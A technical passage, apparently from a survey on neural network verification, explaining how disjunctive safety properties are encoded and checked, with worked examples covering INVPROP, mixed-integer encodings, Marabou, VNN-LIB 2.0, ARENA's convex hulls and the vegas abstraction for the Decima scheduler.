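Weighting can fail when the network's outputs form a non-convex set. Suppose the outputs in the example are instead y1 = max(0, x) and y2 = max(0, −x), and an output is unsafe if both values are at least 0.4. The property holds because one value is always zero. But the weighted average w·y1 + (1 − w)·y2 equals w at x = 1 and 1 − w at x = −1, and the larger of these is at least 0.5 for any w, which is above the 0.4 threshold. Any upper bound on a weighted average that holds at both of these outputs also holds at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which is unsafe. Splitting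 once on the sign of x makes each half easy to verify, because one value is zero throughout.

### Output constraints inside bound propagation

Kotha and colleagues built such weights into bound propagation in an algorithm called INVPROP. Ordinary bound propagation works from the precondition alone. INVPROP computes bounds on inputs and hidden neurons under the assumption that the output is unsafe, as DeepSRGR does, but without a linear programming solver. Suppose that the unsafe set is H·f(x) + d ≤ 0, where f(x) is the network's output and each row of H and d gives one inequality. To find a lower bound on a quantity q over the unsafe inputs, the algorithm computes

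max over γ ≥ 0 of min over x of [q + γ·(H·f(x) + d)]

For any γ ≥ 0, the inner minimum is a valid lower bound because the added term is never positive at an unsafe input. INVPROP bounds the inner minimum from below with linear relaxations of the ReLUs and improves γ by gradient ascent. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary bound propagation.

In the linear example, let q be the input x. The quantity to minimise is then x + γ1(0.5 − x) + γ2(0.5 + x). With γ1 = 1 and γ2 = 0, it equals 0.5 everywhere, so any unsafe input has x ≥ 0.5. With γ1 = 2 and γ2 = 1, it equals 1.5 everywhere, so any unsafe input would need x ≥ 1.5. No allowed input is that large, so none is unsafe.

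Assumptions about the output can tighten the bounds on neurons in earlier layers, which in turn improves the bounds in later layers. INVPROP therefore has to pass through the network repeatedly instead of making one forward pass. The computation needed to refine every layer grows quadratically with depth, while that of ordinary propagation grows linearly. For robustness, Kotha and colleagues suggest using output constraints only near the output.

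Adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN raised the number of robustness proofs from 149 to 154 in a test on four networks that classify handwritten digits, with 50 images per network. DeepSRGR's developers reported 133. DeepSRGR averaged between 781 and 8,960 seconds per image, depending on the network, while α,β-CROWN with INVPROP averaged less than nine. Most of the advantage over DeepSRGR came from α,β-CROWN itself, and INVPROP added only a small gain.

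An object-detection network with 167,000 neurons suits the method better, because its unsafe set is a conjunction and INVPROP can use all the inequalities at once. Kotha and colleagues set aside 348 of the 464 instances as too easy. Of the remaining 116 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 48 within five minutes. INVPROP added six more proofs and made almost all of the proofs faster.

A disjunctive unsafe set doesn't fit the form H·f(x) + d ≤ 0, so the verifier has to either run INVPROP for each disjunct, with separate weights and bounds, or first convert the disjunction into an equivalent constraint on a larger network.

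### Adding neurons that compute the formula

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, show how to make that conversion. Their method shrinks a network by merging neurons in such a way that the output can only increase, so they need a single output and an unsafe set of the form "output above a constant". For the unsafe set y2 > y1 ∨ y2 > y3, they add three neurons:

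t1 = ReLU(y2 − y1),  t2 = ReLU(y2 − y3),  z = t1 + t2

Neither t1 nor t2 can be negative, so z is positive exactly when at least one of them is positive, that is, when at least one disjunct holds. For the scores (1, 2, 4), t1 is 1, t2 is 0 and z is 1, because y2 exceeds y1 but not y3. A single query, z > 0, replaces the original two. Elboher and colleagues note that the same approach covers formulas of any Boolean structure, and that the number of added neurons is typically negligible compared with the size of the network.

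This encoding preserves the answer for strict inequalities but not for ties. If y1 = y2, then t1 is 0, just as it is when y1 is much larger than y2. The three-output property counts a tie as unsafe, so the check z > 0 would miss it. Adding a small positive number δ inside each ReLU catches the tie but also treats leads smaller than δ as unsafe.

The encoding is exact only if the verifier treats the added ReLUs exactly. In the three-output network, y2 − y1 can be as low as −4.8, and linear bounds give an upper limit of 0.2. When both inputs are 0, y2 − y1 is −2.8 and the true ReLU(y2 − y1) is 0, but the triangle relaxation over this range allows values up to 0.08, so the relaxed z can be positive even where y1 is much larger than y2.

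The relaxation guarantees that z is zero only if the input to every added ReLU has an upper bound of zero or less. In that case the verifier has already refuted each disjunct separately, so combining them gains nothing in the first, approximate pass. Combining them helps during the search, because branch and bound can split a hidden ReLU once for all the disjuncts and split an added ReLU only where some disjunct is still unresolved. On the positive side of that split, y2 > y1 becomes an ordinary constraint, and the verifier is checking the original disjunct again.

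### Max and min layers

Bunel and colleagues, in their work on branch and bound, extended the network another way, by adding units that take a maximum or minimum. Let d_i be the amount by which the i-th unsafe condition holds, so the condition holds when d_i ≥ 0. At least one condition holds if max(d_1, d_2, …) ≥ 0, and all of them hold if min(d_1, d_2, …) ≥ 0. Nested formulas become nested layers without being expanded. For the ten backup channels, the network takes a maximum over three numbers per channel and outputs the minimum of the ten results.

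This output is 0 at a tie and negative at a safe output, so unlike z, it handles ties correctly. It also preserves how far the output is from violating the property, whereas z is 0 for every safe output and otherwise the sum of all the violations.

For strategy-proofness, the layers simplify a great deal. Stage i of job A beats every stage of B by at least min over j of (p′_i − p′_j), which is the same as p′_i minus the highest score in B. Taking the maximum over i turns the whole unsafe set into one inequality:

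max over i in A of p′_i > max over j in B of p′_j

In words, the liar's highest-scoring stage scores higher than everybody else's highest-scoring stage. With four stages in A and six in B, two maxima and one comparison replace four disjuncts of six inequalities each. A ReLU can compute the maximum of two numbers, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), and a maximum over n numbers takes n − 1 such steps, so the complete encoding adds eight ReLUs to the network.

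Relaxing these ReLUs can make an easy disjunction harder to verify. Suppose d_1 = x1 − 1.1 and d_2 = x2 − 1.1, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Each d is at most −0.1, so two separate queries would prove the property immediately. In the combined version, a − b = x1 − x2 ranges from −2 to 2, and the triangle's upper edge is (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. The relaxed maximum is then (x1 + x2)/2 − 0.1, which reaches 0.9 when both inputs are 1, so the proof fails even though both disjuncts are impossible. A verifier can avoid this particular loss by adding the constraint that a maximum never exceeds the largest upper bound of its inputs.

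For a conjunction, the result depends on the ReLU's lower line. The minimum of two numbers is min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), and any line α(a − b) with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for the ReLU. Substituting it gives

min(a, b) ≤ (1 − α)a + αb

This is the weighted average from before, with the slope α as the weight. In the example with y1 = x and y2 = −x, α = 0.5 proves that the minimum never exceeds 0, while the simple choices α = 0 and α = 1 both fail. A verifier that optimises the slopes of its lower lines can therefore find the joint refutation without treating conjunctions specially.

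### Binary variables

Mixed-integer programming can express an "or" without changing the network. For each disjunct a_i·y ≤ c_i, the encoding adds a variable b_i that must be 0 or 1:

a_i·y ≤ c_i + M_i(1 − b_i),  b_1 + b_2 + … + b_m ≥ 1

The constant M_i is an upper bound on a_i·y − c_i. When b_i is 1, the disjunct has to hold, and when b_i is 0, the inequality is so loose that it excludes nothing. The last constraint forces the solver to choose at least one disjunct. For the three-output property, neither y1 − y2 nor y1 − y3 can exceed 4.8, so the constraints are:

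y1 − y2 ≤ 4.8(1 − b_1),  y1 − y3 ≤ 4.8(1 − b_2),  b_1 + b_2 ≥ 1

The encoding is exact as long as every M_i is large enough. If one is too small, the constraints may exclude a real violation, and the verifier may wrongly report that the property holds.

Binary variables also make it possible to count. If the last constraint requires the sum to be at least 5, the solver has to find five conditions that hold together, without a list of all the ways to choose them. The table compares the two approaches for requirements whose flat lists are long.

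| Requirement | Disjuncts in a flat list | Binary variables | Constraint on their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most two of 20 alarms sound | 1,140 | 20 | at least 3 |
| Relaxed top-K robustness with ten classes and K = 3, where k may vary between inputs | up to 3,024 | 46 | at least 1 for each k |
| The true label is in the top five of 100 | about 71.5 million | 99 | at least 5 |
| At most two pixels of a 64 × 64 image change class, with ten classes | about 8.3 trillion | 36,864 | at least 3 in total, and at most 1 per pixel |

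Even with a short encoding, the solver has to try a huge number of combinations in the worst case, but it can discard many at once when a partial choice is already impossible.

The number it discards depends on the relaxation, in which each b_i may be any number from 0 to 1. In the three-output example, the solver can set both variables to 0.5, and the constraints then admit outputs where y1 leads each rival by as much as 2.4. The relaxation is looser for longer disjunctions. With 99 variables whose sum must be at least 5, each can be about 0.05, so every comparison is barely enforced. Smaller values of M_i tighten the relaxation, so it helps to compute good bounds on the outputs first. Once the solver fixes b_i at 1, the i-th disjunct applies in full, and relaxing b_i no longer causes any error.

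### Disjunctions as constraints in a solver

An SMT-style verifier can keep the disjunction as it is and split it into cases during the search. Marabou originally supported ReLU and maximum constraints, and version 2.0 supports more than ten types, including disjunctions of conjunctions (disjunctive normal form, or DNF). Marabou handles a DNF constraint much as it handles a ReLU, which is also a choice between linear cases. Users can therefore constrain the outputs, inputs and hidden neurons in one query, without adding neurons or choosing constants such as M_i.

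Wu, Isac and colleagues describe how Marabou tightens the bounds on all variables before and during the search to avoid splits. Tighter bounds may leave a constraint with only one possible case. Adding new equations at every split would be slow, so the preprocessor prepares them in advance. For y = max(x1, x2), it introduces two non-negative variables, a1 = y − x1 and a2 = y − x2. The maximum equals at least one of its arguments, so either a1 ≤ 0 or a2 ≤ 0, and each case only changes a bound. The developers measured that this cut the running time of the solver's linear programming engine by more than half.

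The case analysis is exact, but during the search the linear program can contain only a convex relaxation of the unresolved disjunctions. This relaxation loses precision, as the other encodings do, but the loss disappears case by case as the solver splits. Marabou can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, with either exact constraints or a relaxation.

Marabou can record its case analysis so that another program can check it. For each case it rules out, it can store weights that combine the linear equations into one that the variable bounds contradict. These weights work like those that refuted the "and" above, but apply to all the equations in the case. This option supports both disjunctions and maxima. On ACAS Xu, Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 queries, covering more than 1.46 million cases, and its own checker confirmed over 99.99% of those cases.

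Decima's graph structure is hard to express in the standard file format for networks, so researchers entered both the scheduler and the strategy-proofness property by hand through Marabou's programming interface. This flexibility comes with weaker performance. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou solved 594 instances without a graphics processor and came second to α,β-CROWN, which used one and solved 721. Wu, Isac and colleagues report that the gap was wider on larger networks.

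### What VNN-LIB allows

Solvers in the annual competition use VNN-LIB, the common language for verification queries. Version 1.0 had no formal syntax, and tool developers implemented incompatible variants. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the current version in December 2025. Version 2.0 adds a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means.

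Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out that grammar. A query declares one or more networks and then lists assertions about their inputs, outputs and, if necessary, hidden values. It has a solution if some input makes all the assertions true together, so there is an implicit "and" between them. Within an assertion, "and" and "or" can take two or more arguments and nest to any depth. After a line with the version number, the three-output query looks like this:

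```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (or (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])))
```

Indices start at 0, so Y[0] is y1. The last line contains both disjuncts. Strategy-proofness would need an "or" containing one "and" for each stage of job A. The format has no "not" and no quantifiers such as "for every", so whoever writes a query has to work out the negation first and write the unsafe set directly.

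A query's only variables are the values of its networks, which rules out the binary encoding above. Its only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it has no maximum either. Counting alarms or outscoring labels requires a nested formula or extra network layers that do the counting. If layers are added, the file that the tool verifies is no longer the network in use. Roy and colleagues raise this objection to the older practice of merging several networks into one file to get around the limits of version 1.0.

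The type "real" in the example lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, so a proof may not cover the rounding that occurs when a computer runs the network. The encodings in this section are likewise exact only in real arithmetic. A query can instead declare a floating-point type such as float32, which requires the verifier to account for rounding.

A tool can conform to the standard without supporting every feature. Version 2.0 defines named subsets of the language and a standard command for reporting what a verifier supports. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports automatically, so users can search for a tool that fits their query. The standard defines what an "or" means but not how a solver should handle it. Two tools can therefore accept the same nested formula, while one expands it into thousands of queries and the other searches it as a single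 problem.

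## Replacing several disjuncts by their convex hull

An approximate verifier can also replace several disjuncts with one convex region that contains them all. If no allowed input reaches this region, none reaches any of the disjuncts. The smallest such region is the *convex hull* of the disjuncts. ARENA, which Zhong and colleagues presented in January 2023, applies this idea to image classifiers and treats up to five wrong labels at once. It builds on DeepSRGR, which treats them one at a time.

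### DeepSRGR's loop for one label

In the three-output example, DeepSRGR raised the lower bound on y1 − y2 from −0.2 to 0.7 by assuming that y1 ≤ y2. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies the same cycle to every wrong label t whose score y_t might reach the correct label's score y_c. In each round, linear programs tighten the ranges of the inputs and undecided ReLUs under the assumption that y_c ≤ y_t, and DeepPoly then runs again within those ranges, treating a ReLU as linear if its range no longer crosses zero.

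In exact arithmetic, the loop never excludes a real violation. Any allowed input on which label t reaches y_c satisfies every constraint in the linear programs, so it stays within the tightened bounds and inside the new abstraction. The prototype, however, ignores rounding errors.

Narrower ranges don't always give a tighter abstraction, because DeepPoly keeps only one lower line per ReLU and may switch lines when the range changes. When a ReLU's input lies between −2 and 3, DeepPoly uses the line "output ≥ input", which excludes an output of 0 at input 1. If the range shrinks to [−2, 1], it switches to "output ≥ 0", which allows an output of 0 at input 1. DeepSRGR therefore keeps the bounds from the linear programs alongside the new ones. Its linear programs use the full triangle, which has both lower lines.

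Solving the linear programs takes a lot of computation. For one handwritten digit and a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, DeepPoly could not rule out nine wrong labels and left 987 ReLUs undecided. Each round of DeepSRGR needs two linear programs for each of the 784 pixels and each undecided ReLU, or about 3,500. DeepSRGR took 29 rounds to rule out the nine labels, so this image may have required about 100,000 linear programs.

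On four networks with 50 images each, DeepPoly alone proved between 14 and 25 images per network robust, and the extra work in DeepSRGR raised that to between 25 and 36. Yang and colleagues also raised the limit from five rounds to 20 for 15 images that DeepSRGR had failed to prove robust. This proved two of them, and a limit of 50 added none.

When DeepSRGR moves to the next label, it discards the neuron bounds but keeps its conclusion about the previous label. In the example, once it has ruled out y2, it can add the constraint y1 ≥ y2 while checking y3, which shrinks the region it still has to refute. Yang and colleagues therefore start with the labels that look easiest to rule out, those with the highest lower bound on y_c − y_t.

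### Building the hull

A linear program's constraints can't include an "or", so Zhong and colleagues use the convex hull of several disjuncts instead. One loop can then replace several loops that would each solve thousands of linear programs.

The construction uses two descriptions of a polytope, a bounded flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. One lists the inequalities that its points satisfy, and the other lists its corners, or vertices. A program can intersect two polytopes by joining their lists of inequalities. It can find the convex hull of their union by pooling their vertices, because every point of the hull is a weighted average of them. The *double description method* converts between the two lists, and ARENA uses the library cddlib for this. One list can be much longer than the other. For example, a cube in n dimensions is described by 2n inequalities but has 2^n vertices.

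ARENA handles a batch of δ wrong labels, where δ is between 2 and 5, as follows:

1. Bound the δ + 1 scores y_c, y_1, …, y_δ jointly.
2. Make one copy of these bounds for each wrong label i, and add y_c ≤ y_i to it.
3. List the vertices of each of the δ resulting polytopes.
4. Pool all the vertices.
5. Convert the pool back into inequalities, and add them to the linear constraints of the relaxed network.

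The joint bounds limit every sum in which each score has the coefficient −1, 0 or 1. Excluding the sum with only zeros, this gives 3^(δ+1) − 1 constraints. For two labels there are 26, of which six limit single scores, 12 limit sums or differences of two scores, and eight involve all three. For five labels there are 728. Covering all ten scores of a ten-class network would take 59,048, and the conversion time can also grow exponentially with the number of scores. Zhong and colleagues stop at five labels because of this growth and the loss of precision.

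After step 5, ARENA continues as DeepSRGR does. It tightens the neuron bounds, reruns DeepPoly and builds a new hull if it needs another round.

### The three-output example

For their illustration, Zhong and colleagues use only the separate ranges of the three scores, y1 in [0.8, 4.8] and both y2 and y3 in [0, 2]. These form a box. Cutting the box with y1 ≤ y2 leaves a polytope with six vertices, and so does cutting it with y1 ≤ y3. The two polytopes share two vertices, and two of the ten distinct ones lie between others, so the hull has eight. Written as (y1, y2, y3), they are:

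(0.8, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 2, 0), (2, 2, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.8), (0.8, 0, 2), (2, 0, 2), (0.8, 2, 2), (2, 2, 2)

The conversion back gives seven inequalities:

y1 ≥ 0.8,  y1 ≤ 2,  y2 ≥ 0,  y2 ≤ 2,  y3 ≥ 0,  y3 ≤ 2,  y1 ≤ y2 + y3

The last one holds under either disjunct, because y1 is no larger than one of the other two scores and the remaining score is never negative.

The bounds in the paper match y3 = max(0, x2 − x1), the mirror image of y2. The upper edges of the two triangles give y2 ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 and y3 ≤ 0.5(x2 − x1) + 1, which add up to y2 + y3 ≤ 2. Since y1 = x1 + x2 + 2.8 can't exceed 2 inside the hull, x1 + x2 is at most −0.8. Both inputs are at least −1, so each is at most 0.2, and x1 − x2 lies between −1.2 and 1.2 instead of −2 and 2.

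When ARENA reruns DeepPoly in this smaller region, the upper bound on y2 becomes 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.6. Subtracting it from y1 gives y1 − y2 ≥ 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 + 2.2, which has a minimum of 0.2 when both inputs are −1. By symmetry, y1 − y3 is also at least 0.2. A single refinement therefore rules out both labels, whereas DeepSRGR needs a separate refinement for each.

### Where precision is lost

The hull contains safe outputs. The point (2, 1, 1) belongs to the hull because it lies halfway between (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2), but it satisfies neither disjunct because y1 exceeds both other scores. The relaxed network allows this output when both inputs are −0.4, so the linear program can't discard that input.

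The points that the hull adds can lie further from the disjuncts when the batch is larger. Suppose five rivals each have a score between 0 and 2. The hull may then contain an output where y_c is 2 and every rival scores only 0.4. This output is the average of five unsafe outputs, each with a different rival at 2 and the others at 0.

The hull is useful only because ARENA bounds the outputs first. Without those bounds, the convex hull of two half-spaces with non-parallel boundaries is the whole space.

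When the outputs are bounded, false points alone do not explain the lost precision, because a hull over *all* the variables would also contain false points, yet the feasibility test would lose no precision. A verifier would build this hull by intersecting the full polytope of the relaxed network, including its inputs and hidden neurons, with each disjunct and taking the convex hull of the pieces. The hull is empty exactly when every piece is empty. If it isn't empty, a linear expression reaches its maximum at a vertex, and every vertex of the hull belongs to one of the pieces, so the maximum is the largest that any single disjunct allows.

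A polytope with hundreds of dimensions usually has too many vertices to list, so ARENA builds the hull only over the δ + 1 scores. This projection loses the connection between the scores and the inputs. In the example, the box contains the point (2, 2, 0), but the relaxed network gives y2 = 2 only at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, where y1 is 2.8.

The 26 joint constraints don't remove this point, even with the tightest values the relaxed network permits, and the final bound stays at 0.2. They help more when a direct limit on y_c − y_i shows that label i can't win. That label's polytope is then empty and contributes no vertices, whereas the box alone might fail to rule the label out.

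The merged query also loses precision because all the disjuncts share one set of neuron bounds. If the input to a ReLU lies between 0.1 and 2 under one disjunct and between −2 and −0.1 under another, two separate queries would fix the ReLU as on and off respectively. The merged query must allow inputs from −2 to 2, so the ReLU stays undecided and DeepPoly encloses it in a large triangle. An exact hull over all the variables has the same problem.

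The three-output example is small enough that we can separate the two losses. The third row of the table follows from the network's formulas, and ARENA doesn't compute it.

| Constraint added to the relaxed network | Range of x1 − x2 | Triangle's height at zero | Lower bound on y1 − y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 to 2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Hull over the three scores | −1.2 to 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Exact hull over all variables | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
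| y1 ≤ y2 alone | −0.13 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In every row, the bound equals the true minimum, 0.8, minus the height of the triangle. Merging the labels lowers the bound by 0.5 in total, with 0.4 due to the projection and 0.1 due to the shared neuron bounds.

Tighter output bounds would recover the larger part of the loss. In the relaxed network, y1 is at most 1.2 if y1 ≤ y2, and the same limit holds if y1 ≤ y3. Finding these two limits would take two more linear programs. Using y1 ≤ 1.2 instead of y1 ≤ 2 in the hull forces x1 + x2 to be at most −1.6, which gives the same bound of 0.6 as the exact hull. As published, ARENA uses one set of joint bounds for the whole batch and computes them without assuming that any particular label has the highest output.

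### Choosing which labels to merge

ARENA reverses DeepSRGR's order and starts with the label that has the lowest bound on y_c − y_t, which is probably the hardest to rule out. The image stays undecided if even one label cannot be ruled out, so failing early saves the time the easier labels would have taken. But the hardest label then no longer benefits from conclusions about the others.

Because merging loses precision, ARENA examines labels one at a time until one takes two rounds or fewer, then merges the remaining labels in batches of up to δ. Suppose nine labels are open, δ is five, the first and hardest label takes four rounds, and the next takes two. The other seven then form one batch of five and one of two, so ARENA runs four loops instead of nine. For large networks, users can switch this rule off and merge from the start.

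If ARENA can neither rule out a batch nor find a real counterexample, it doesn't split the batch. It stops and reports the image as inconclusive, even if it could have proved each label separately. A more cautious version could then check the labels one at a time, but it would have to solve more linear programs.

Another setting ends the loop when a round fixes no further ReLUs. Yang and colleagues' 50-round runs support this choice. For the 13 labels they couldn't rule out, no ReLU changed its status after the ninth round.

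### The effect of batch size

Zhong and colleagues tested different batch sizes on three networks that classify handwritten digits. In the table, M_6_200 has six layers of 200 neurons, and the other names follow the same pattern. Each cell gives the number of images that ARENA proved through refinement and the average time for those images. Neither figure includes images that DeepPoly had already proved.

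| Labels per batch | M_3_100 | M_6_100 | M_6_200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 41 in 142.9 s | 22 in 1,414.4 s | 26 in 4,809.7 s |
| 2 | 39 in 144.7 s | 22 in 1,312.6 s | 23 in 2,552.2 s |
| 3 | 39 in 135.6 s | 22 in 1,250.5 s | 23 in 1,828.2 s |
| 4 | 39 in 125.0 s | 22 in 1,202.4 s | 23 in 1,663.2 s |
| 5 | 38 in 127.8 s | 22 in 1,047.9 s | 23 in 1,297.0 s |

On M_6_200, batches of five cut the average time by 73%, but three images could no longer be verified. The averages therefore cover different sets of images, and those three may have been among the slowest. If they took about 22,000 seconds each without merging, the other 23 averaged about 2,550 seconds without it, and batches of two saved no time on them. Such times are conceivable, since DeepSRGR's original Python version needed 23,157 seconds for its slowest image on a network of the same size.

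The comparison between batches of two and five is more convincing, because ARENA verified 23 images with either size and the average time fell by 49%. On M_6_100 the number of verified images never changed, and batches of five reduced the time by 26%. Merging helped little on M_3_100, where batches of two were slightly slower than no merging. The time needed to build a hull depends on the number of labels, so it probably matters more on a small network, where the linear programs are quick to solve.

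### Hulls of hidden neurons

ARENA also uses convex hulls inside the network to address the imprecision that extra rounds of DeepSRGR couldn't remove. The triangle relaxation encloses each ReLU separately and ignores how the inputs of different ReLUs depend on each other. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) encloses several neurons together and reports robustness proofs on ReLU networks for up to 14% more images than earlier methods.

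Tang, Zheng and Liu, in *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*, explain how PRIMA replaces the disjuncts for a group of ReLUs by an approximate convex hull. PRIMA bounds the ReLUs' inputs jointly, then splits the resulting polytope wherever one of the inputs is zero, so that each ReLU is linear within each piece. Three ReLUs give up to eight pieces. PRIMA then adds the ReLU outputs as new dimensions and merges the pieces in pairs, taking an approximate convex hull each time. Whether a ReLU is on or off is a disjunction, and PRIMA treats it much as ARENA treats a choice between wrong labels.

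Suppose that two ReLUs have inputs z1 and z2 and outputs r1 and r2, and that |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. Each input can range from −2 to 2, so relaxing each ReLU to its own triangle gives r1 + r2 ≤ 2 + (z1 + z2)/2. But max(0, z) equals (z + |z|)/2, so the bound on |z1| + |z2| makes the true limit r1 + r2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2. Zhong and colleagues list a constraint of this form in their example of a two-neuron hull. ARENA puts the undecided ReLUs of a layer into groups of three, with one neuron shared between neighbouring groups, and adds PRIMA's constraints for each group to its linear programs.

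### Comparisons with other tools

Zhong and colleagues compared the complete ARENA tool with its competitors on the first 100 test images of each dataset. They rewrote DeepSRGR, originally a Python program, in C so that the difference in programming language would not affect the comparison. ARENA found a proof or a counterexample for 15.8% more images than DeepSRGR on average, in a similar amount of time. This comparison does not separate the effects of the multi-neuron constraints, the search for counterexamples and the merging of labels. Only the batch-size study isolates merging, which saved time there but never increased the number of proofs.

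Across the ten networks on which both tools ran, ARENA decided 582 images and PRIMA 438. That is a third more, so the reported advantage of 16.6% is presumably a difference in percentage points. Almost half of the gap comes from counterexamples, of which ARENA found 65 and PRIMA two. ARENA finds them during refinement, when it tests every solution from its linear programs on the real network. PRIMA was faster on nine of the ten networks, by a factor of between 2 and 16. Zhong and colleagues chose ARENA's settings separately for each network, while PRIMA ran with a single configuration that PRIMA's developers had reported for one convolutional network.

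ARENA proved more images than the August 2022 version of α,β-CROWN on all five networks tested. This advantage still appears in the talk abstract on the POPL 2023 conference site. Zhong and colleagues then reran the comparison on 11 networks with the November 2022 version, and α,β-CROWN decided 939 images to ARENA's 665. On every network, α,β-CROWN decided more images and was faster, by a factor of between 2 and about 225. ARENA still proved more images on one CIFAR-10 network, 31 to 21. Part of the speed difference is due to hardware, since only α,β-CROWN used a GPU.

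### Later work

Later research has developed the parts of ARENA but does not seem to have returned to convex hulls of several output labels. *Yuyi Zhong's homepage* lists REDNet as the next project, followed by work on verification with graphics processors. REDNet, described in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023), makes the network smaller before another tool verifies it.

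Hulls of hidden neurons have received more attention. Tang and colleagues estimate the volume of each candidate hull with little computation, then compute only the hulls that appear tight. On a large CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the average number of groups from about 7,000 to 1,100 and the time per image from 407.5 to 199.4 seconds, and it produced the same 158 proofs. The projects WraLU and WraAct, which Zhongkui Ma describes on a personal website, also approximate hulls of activation functions.

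Like DeepSRGR, the more recent *Out of the Shadows* (2025) uses the specification to narrow the inputs. It shrinks the input set repeatedly within branch and bound. Because it uses only matrix operations, a GPU can process whole batches of subproblems without solving thousands of separate linear programs.

ARENA's published method covers only robustness, where each disjunct is a single comparison. The same construction could handle Decima's strategy-proofness by intersecting the joint bounds with all of a disjunct's inequalities. But with four stages in job A and six across the other jobs, the hull would span ten scores and again need 59,048 joint constraints. Wu and colleagues avoid a hull of this size by merging the stages earlier, at their node embeddings.

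## Representing many graph nodes by one abstract node

An image classifier has separate weights for each label in its last layer, so ARENA merges labels only after the network has computed their scores. The scheduler Decima scores every stage with the same small network, and only the inputs differ. In 2022, Wu and colleagues built vegas, a verifier for such schedulers that merges stages at the input of this small network.

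### Message passing and the shared prediction network

Decima computes its node embeddings by *message passing*. In each round, the networks f and g carry information along the edges of the graph, so the embedding e_i of stage i depends on the stages that come after it.

No edges connect different jobs, so an embedding carries information about its own job only. Information about the rest of the cluster reaches the score through a summary z, which in Decima consists of the job and cluster vectors. The score of stage i is

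p_i = h(e_i, z)

where h is the *prediction network*. All stages of a job share the same z. If the owner of job A overstates A's work, the embeddings in all other jobs stay the same, and only z can change their scores.

Wu and colleagues trained their own copy of Decima with the original settings. Each of its embedding networks has eight output neurons, so each embedding is a list of eight numbers. The prediction network has four layers, with 32, 16, 8 and 1 neurons.

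Verifiers need a fixed sequence of layers, so vegas unrolls the message passing by writing out a copy of f and g for each use and connecting the copies in order. The unrolled network has 140 layers, counting weighted sums and activations separately, whereas most verifiers at the time targeted networks with fewer than 20. The median number of activations is 5,845 for clusters with five jobs and 10,997 for clusters with ten. Because the layout of the unrolled network depends on the graph, the precondition can let stage features vary but has to keep the graph fixed.

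### One free embedding for the whole group

Suppose every score in a group of stages must satisfy a requirement φ. For strategy-proofness, the group consists of A's ready stages, and φ(p) means that p fails to beat at least one score from the other jobs. Checking the stages separately takes one query per stage. The query for stage i combines three constraints:

- M_in: the input satisfies the precondition, and the network computes all embeddings and z from it.
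- p_i = h(e_i, z).
- p_i violates φ.

Vegas replaces e_i with a new variable e′ that message passing does not compute. The solver can give e′ any value that satisfies a constraint I(e′), which Wu and colleagues call the *invariant*. The abstract query is then:

- M_in, as before.
- p′ = h(e′, z), where e′ satisfies I.
- p′ violates φ.

The abstraction is sound if refuting this one query proves the requirement for every stage in the group. For that, it is enough that I covers all the real embeddings, meaning that I(e_i) holds for every allowed input and every stage i in the group. The proof takes three steps:

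1. Suppose the abstract query has no solution. Then, for every allowed input and every value e that satisfies I, the score h(e, z) satisfies φ.
2. Pick any allowed input and any stage i in the group. Its embedding e_i satisfies I, so step 1 applies to e = e_i, and h(e_i, z) satisfies φ.
3. But h(e_i, z) is p_i, the real score of stage i.

Step 3 would fail if each stage had its own prediction network. The converse of the result is false because a solution to the abstract query may use a value of e′ that no real stage can have, which makes the counterexample spurious.

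The abstract query removes only the "or" over A's stages and keeps the scores of the other jobs separate. It needs one copy of h for job A, as does each query it replaces, so it is about as large as any one of them.

### Choosing the invariant

The weakest invariant places no constraint on e′. It is sound, but the solver can then choose an e′ that gives an impossibly high score, so the proof will usually fail. At the other extreme, the invariant is that e′ equals one of the group's embeddings e_1, e_2, and so on. This loses no precision, but it moves the disjunction from the scores to the embeddings, and the solver still has to consider every case.

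Vegas uses a forward pass to compute an interval for each of the eight numbers in each embedding. For each position, it then takes the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound in the group. The invariant consists of 16 bounds, however many stages it covers, whereas the number of joint constraints for a hull over the scores grows exponentially.

Intervals lose information in two ways. First, they allow combinations of numbers that no stage has. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, one stage's embedding was (0, 5), another's was (5, 0), and h added the two numbers. Both stages would score 5, but the joined intervals also contain (5, 5), which scores 10. The convex hull of the two embeddings would exclude this point, and the soundness result allows any convex region that contains the real embeddings. But with eight numbers per embedding, each stage's own box can have 256 corners,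 so computing an exact hull may take a long time.

Second, intervals lose the connection between e′ and the input. In the real network, an overstatement changes e_i and z together. The abstract query still computes z exactly from the input, but the solver can pair it with an e′ from a different overstatement.

### Shrinking the group after a failure

If the abstract query fails, vegas makes the group smaller and tries again. Its procedure works as follows:

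1. Bound the embeddings of all stages in the group and join the intervals.
2. Run the abstract query. If it has no solution, every stage in the group satisfies φ, and the property holds.
3. Otherwise, remove the stage whose removal reduces the volume of the joined region the most.
4. Check the removed stage alone, using its real embedding. If it can violate φ, the property is false and the procedure stops. It also stops if this check is inconclusive.
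5. Go back to step 1 with the remaining stages, or report that the property holds if none remain.

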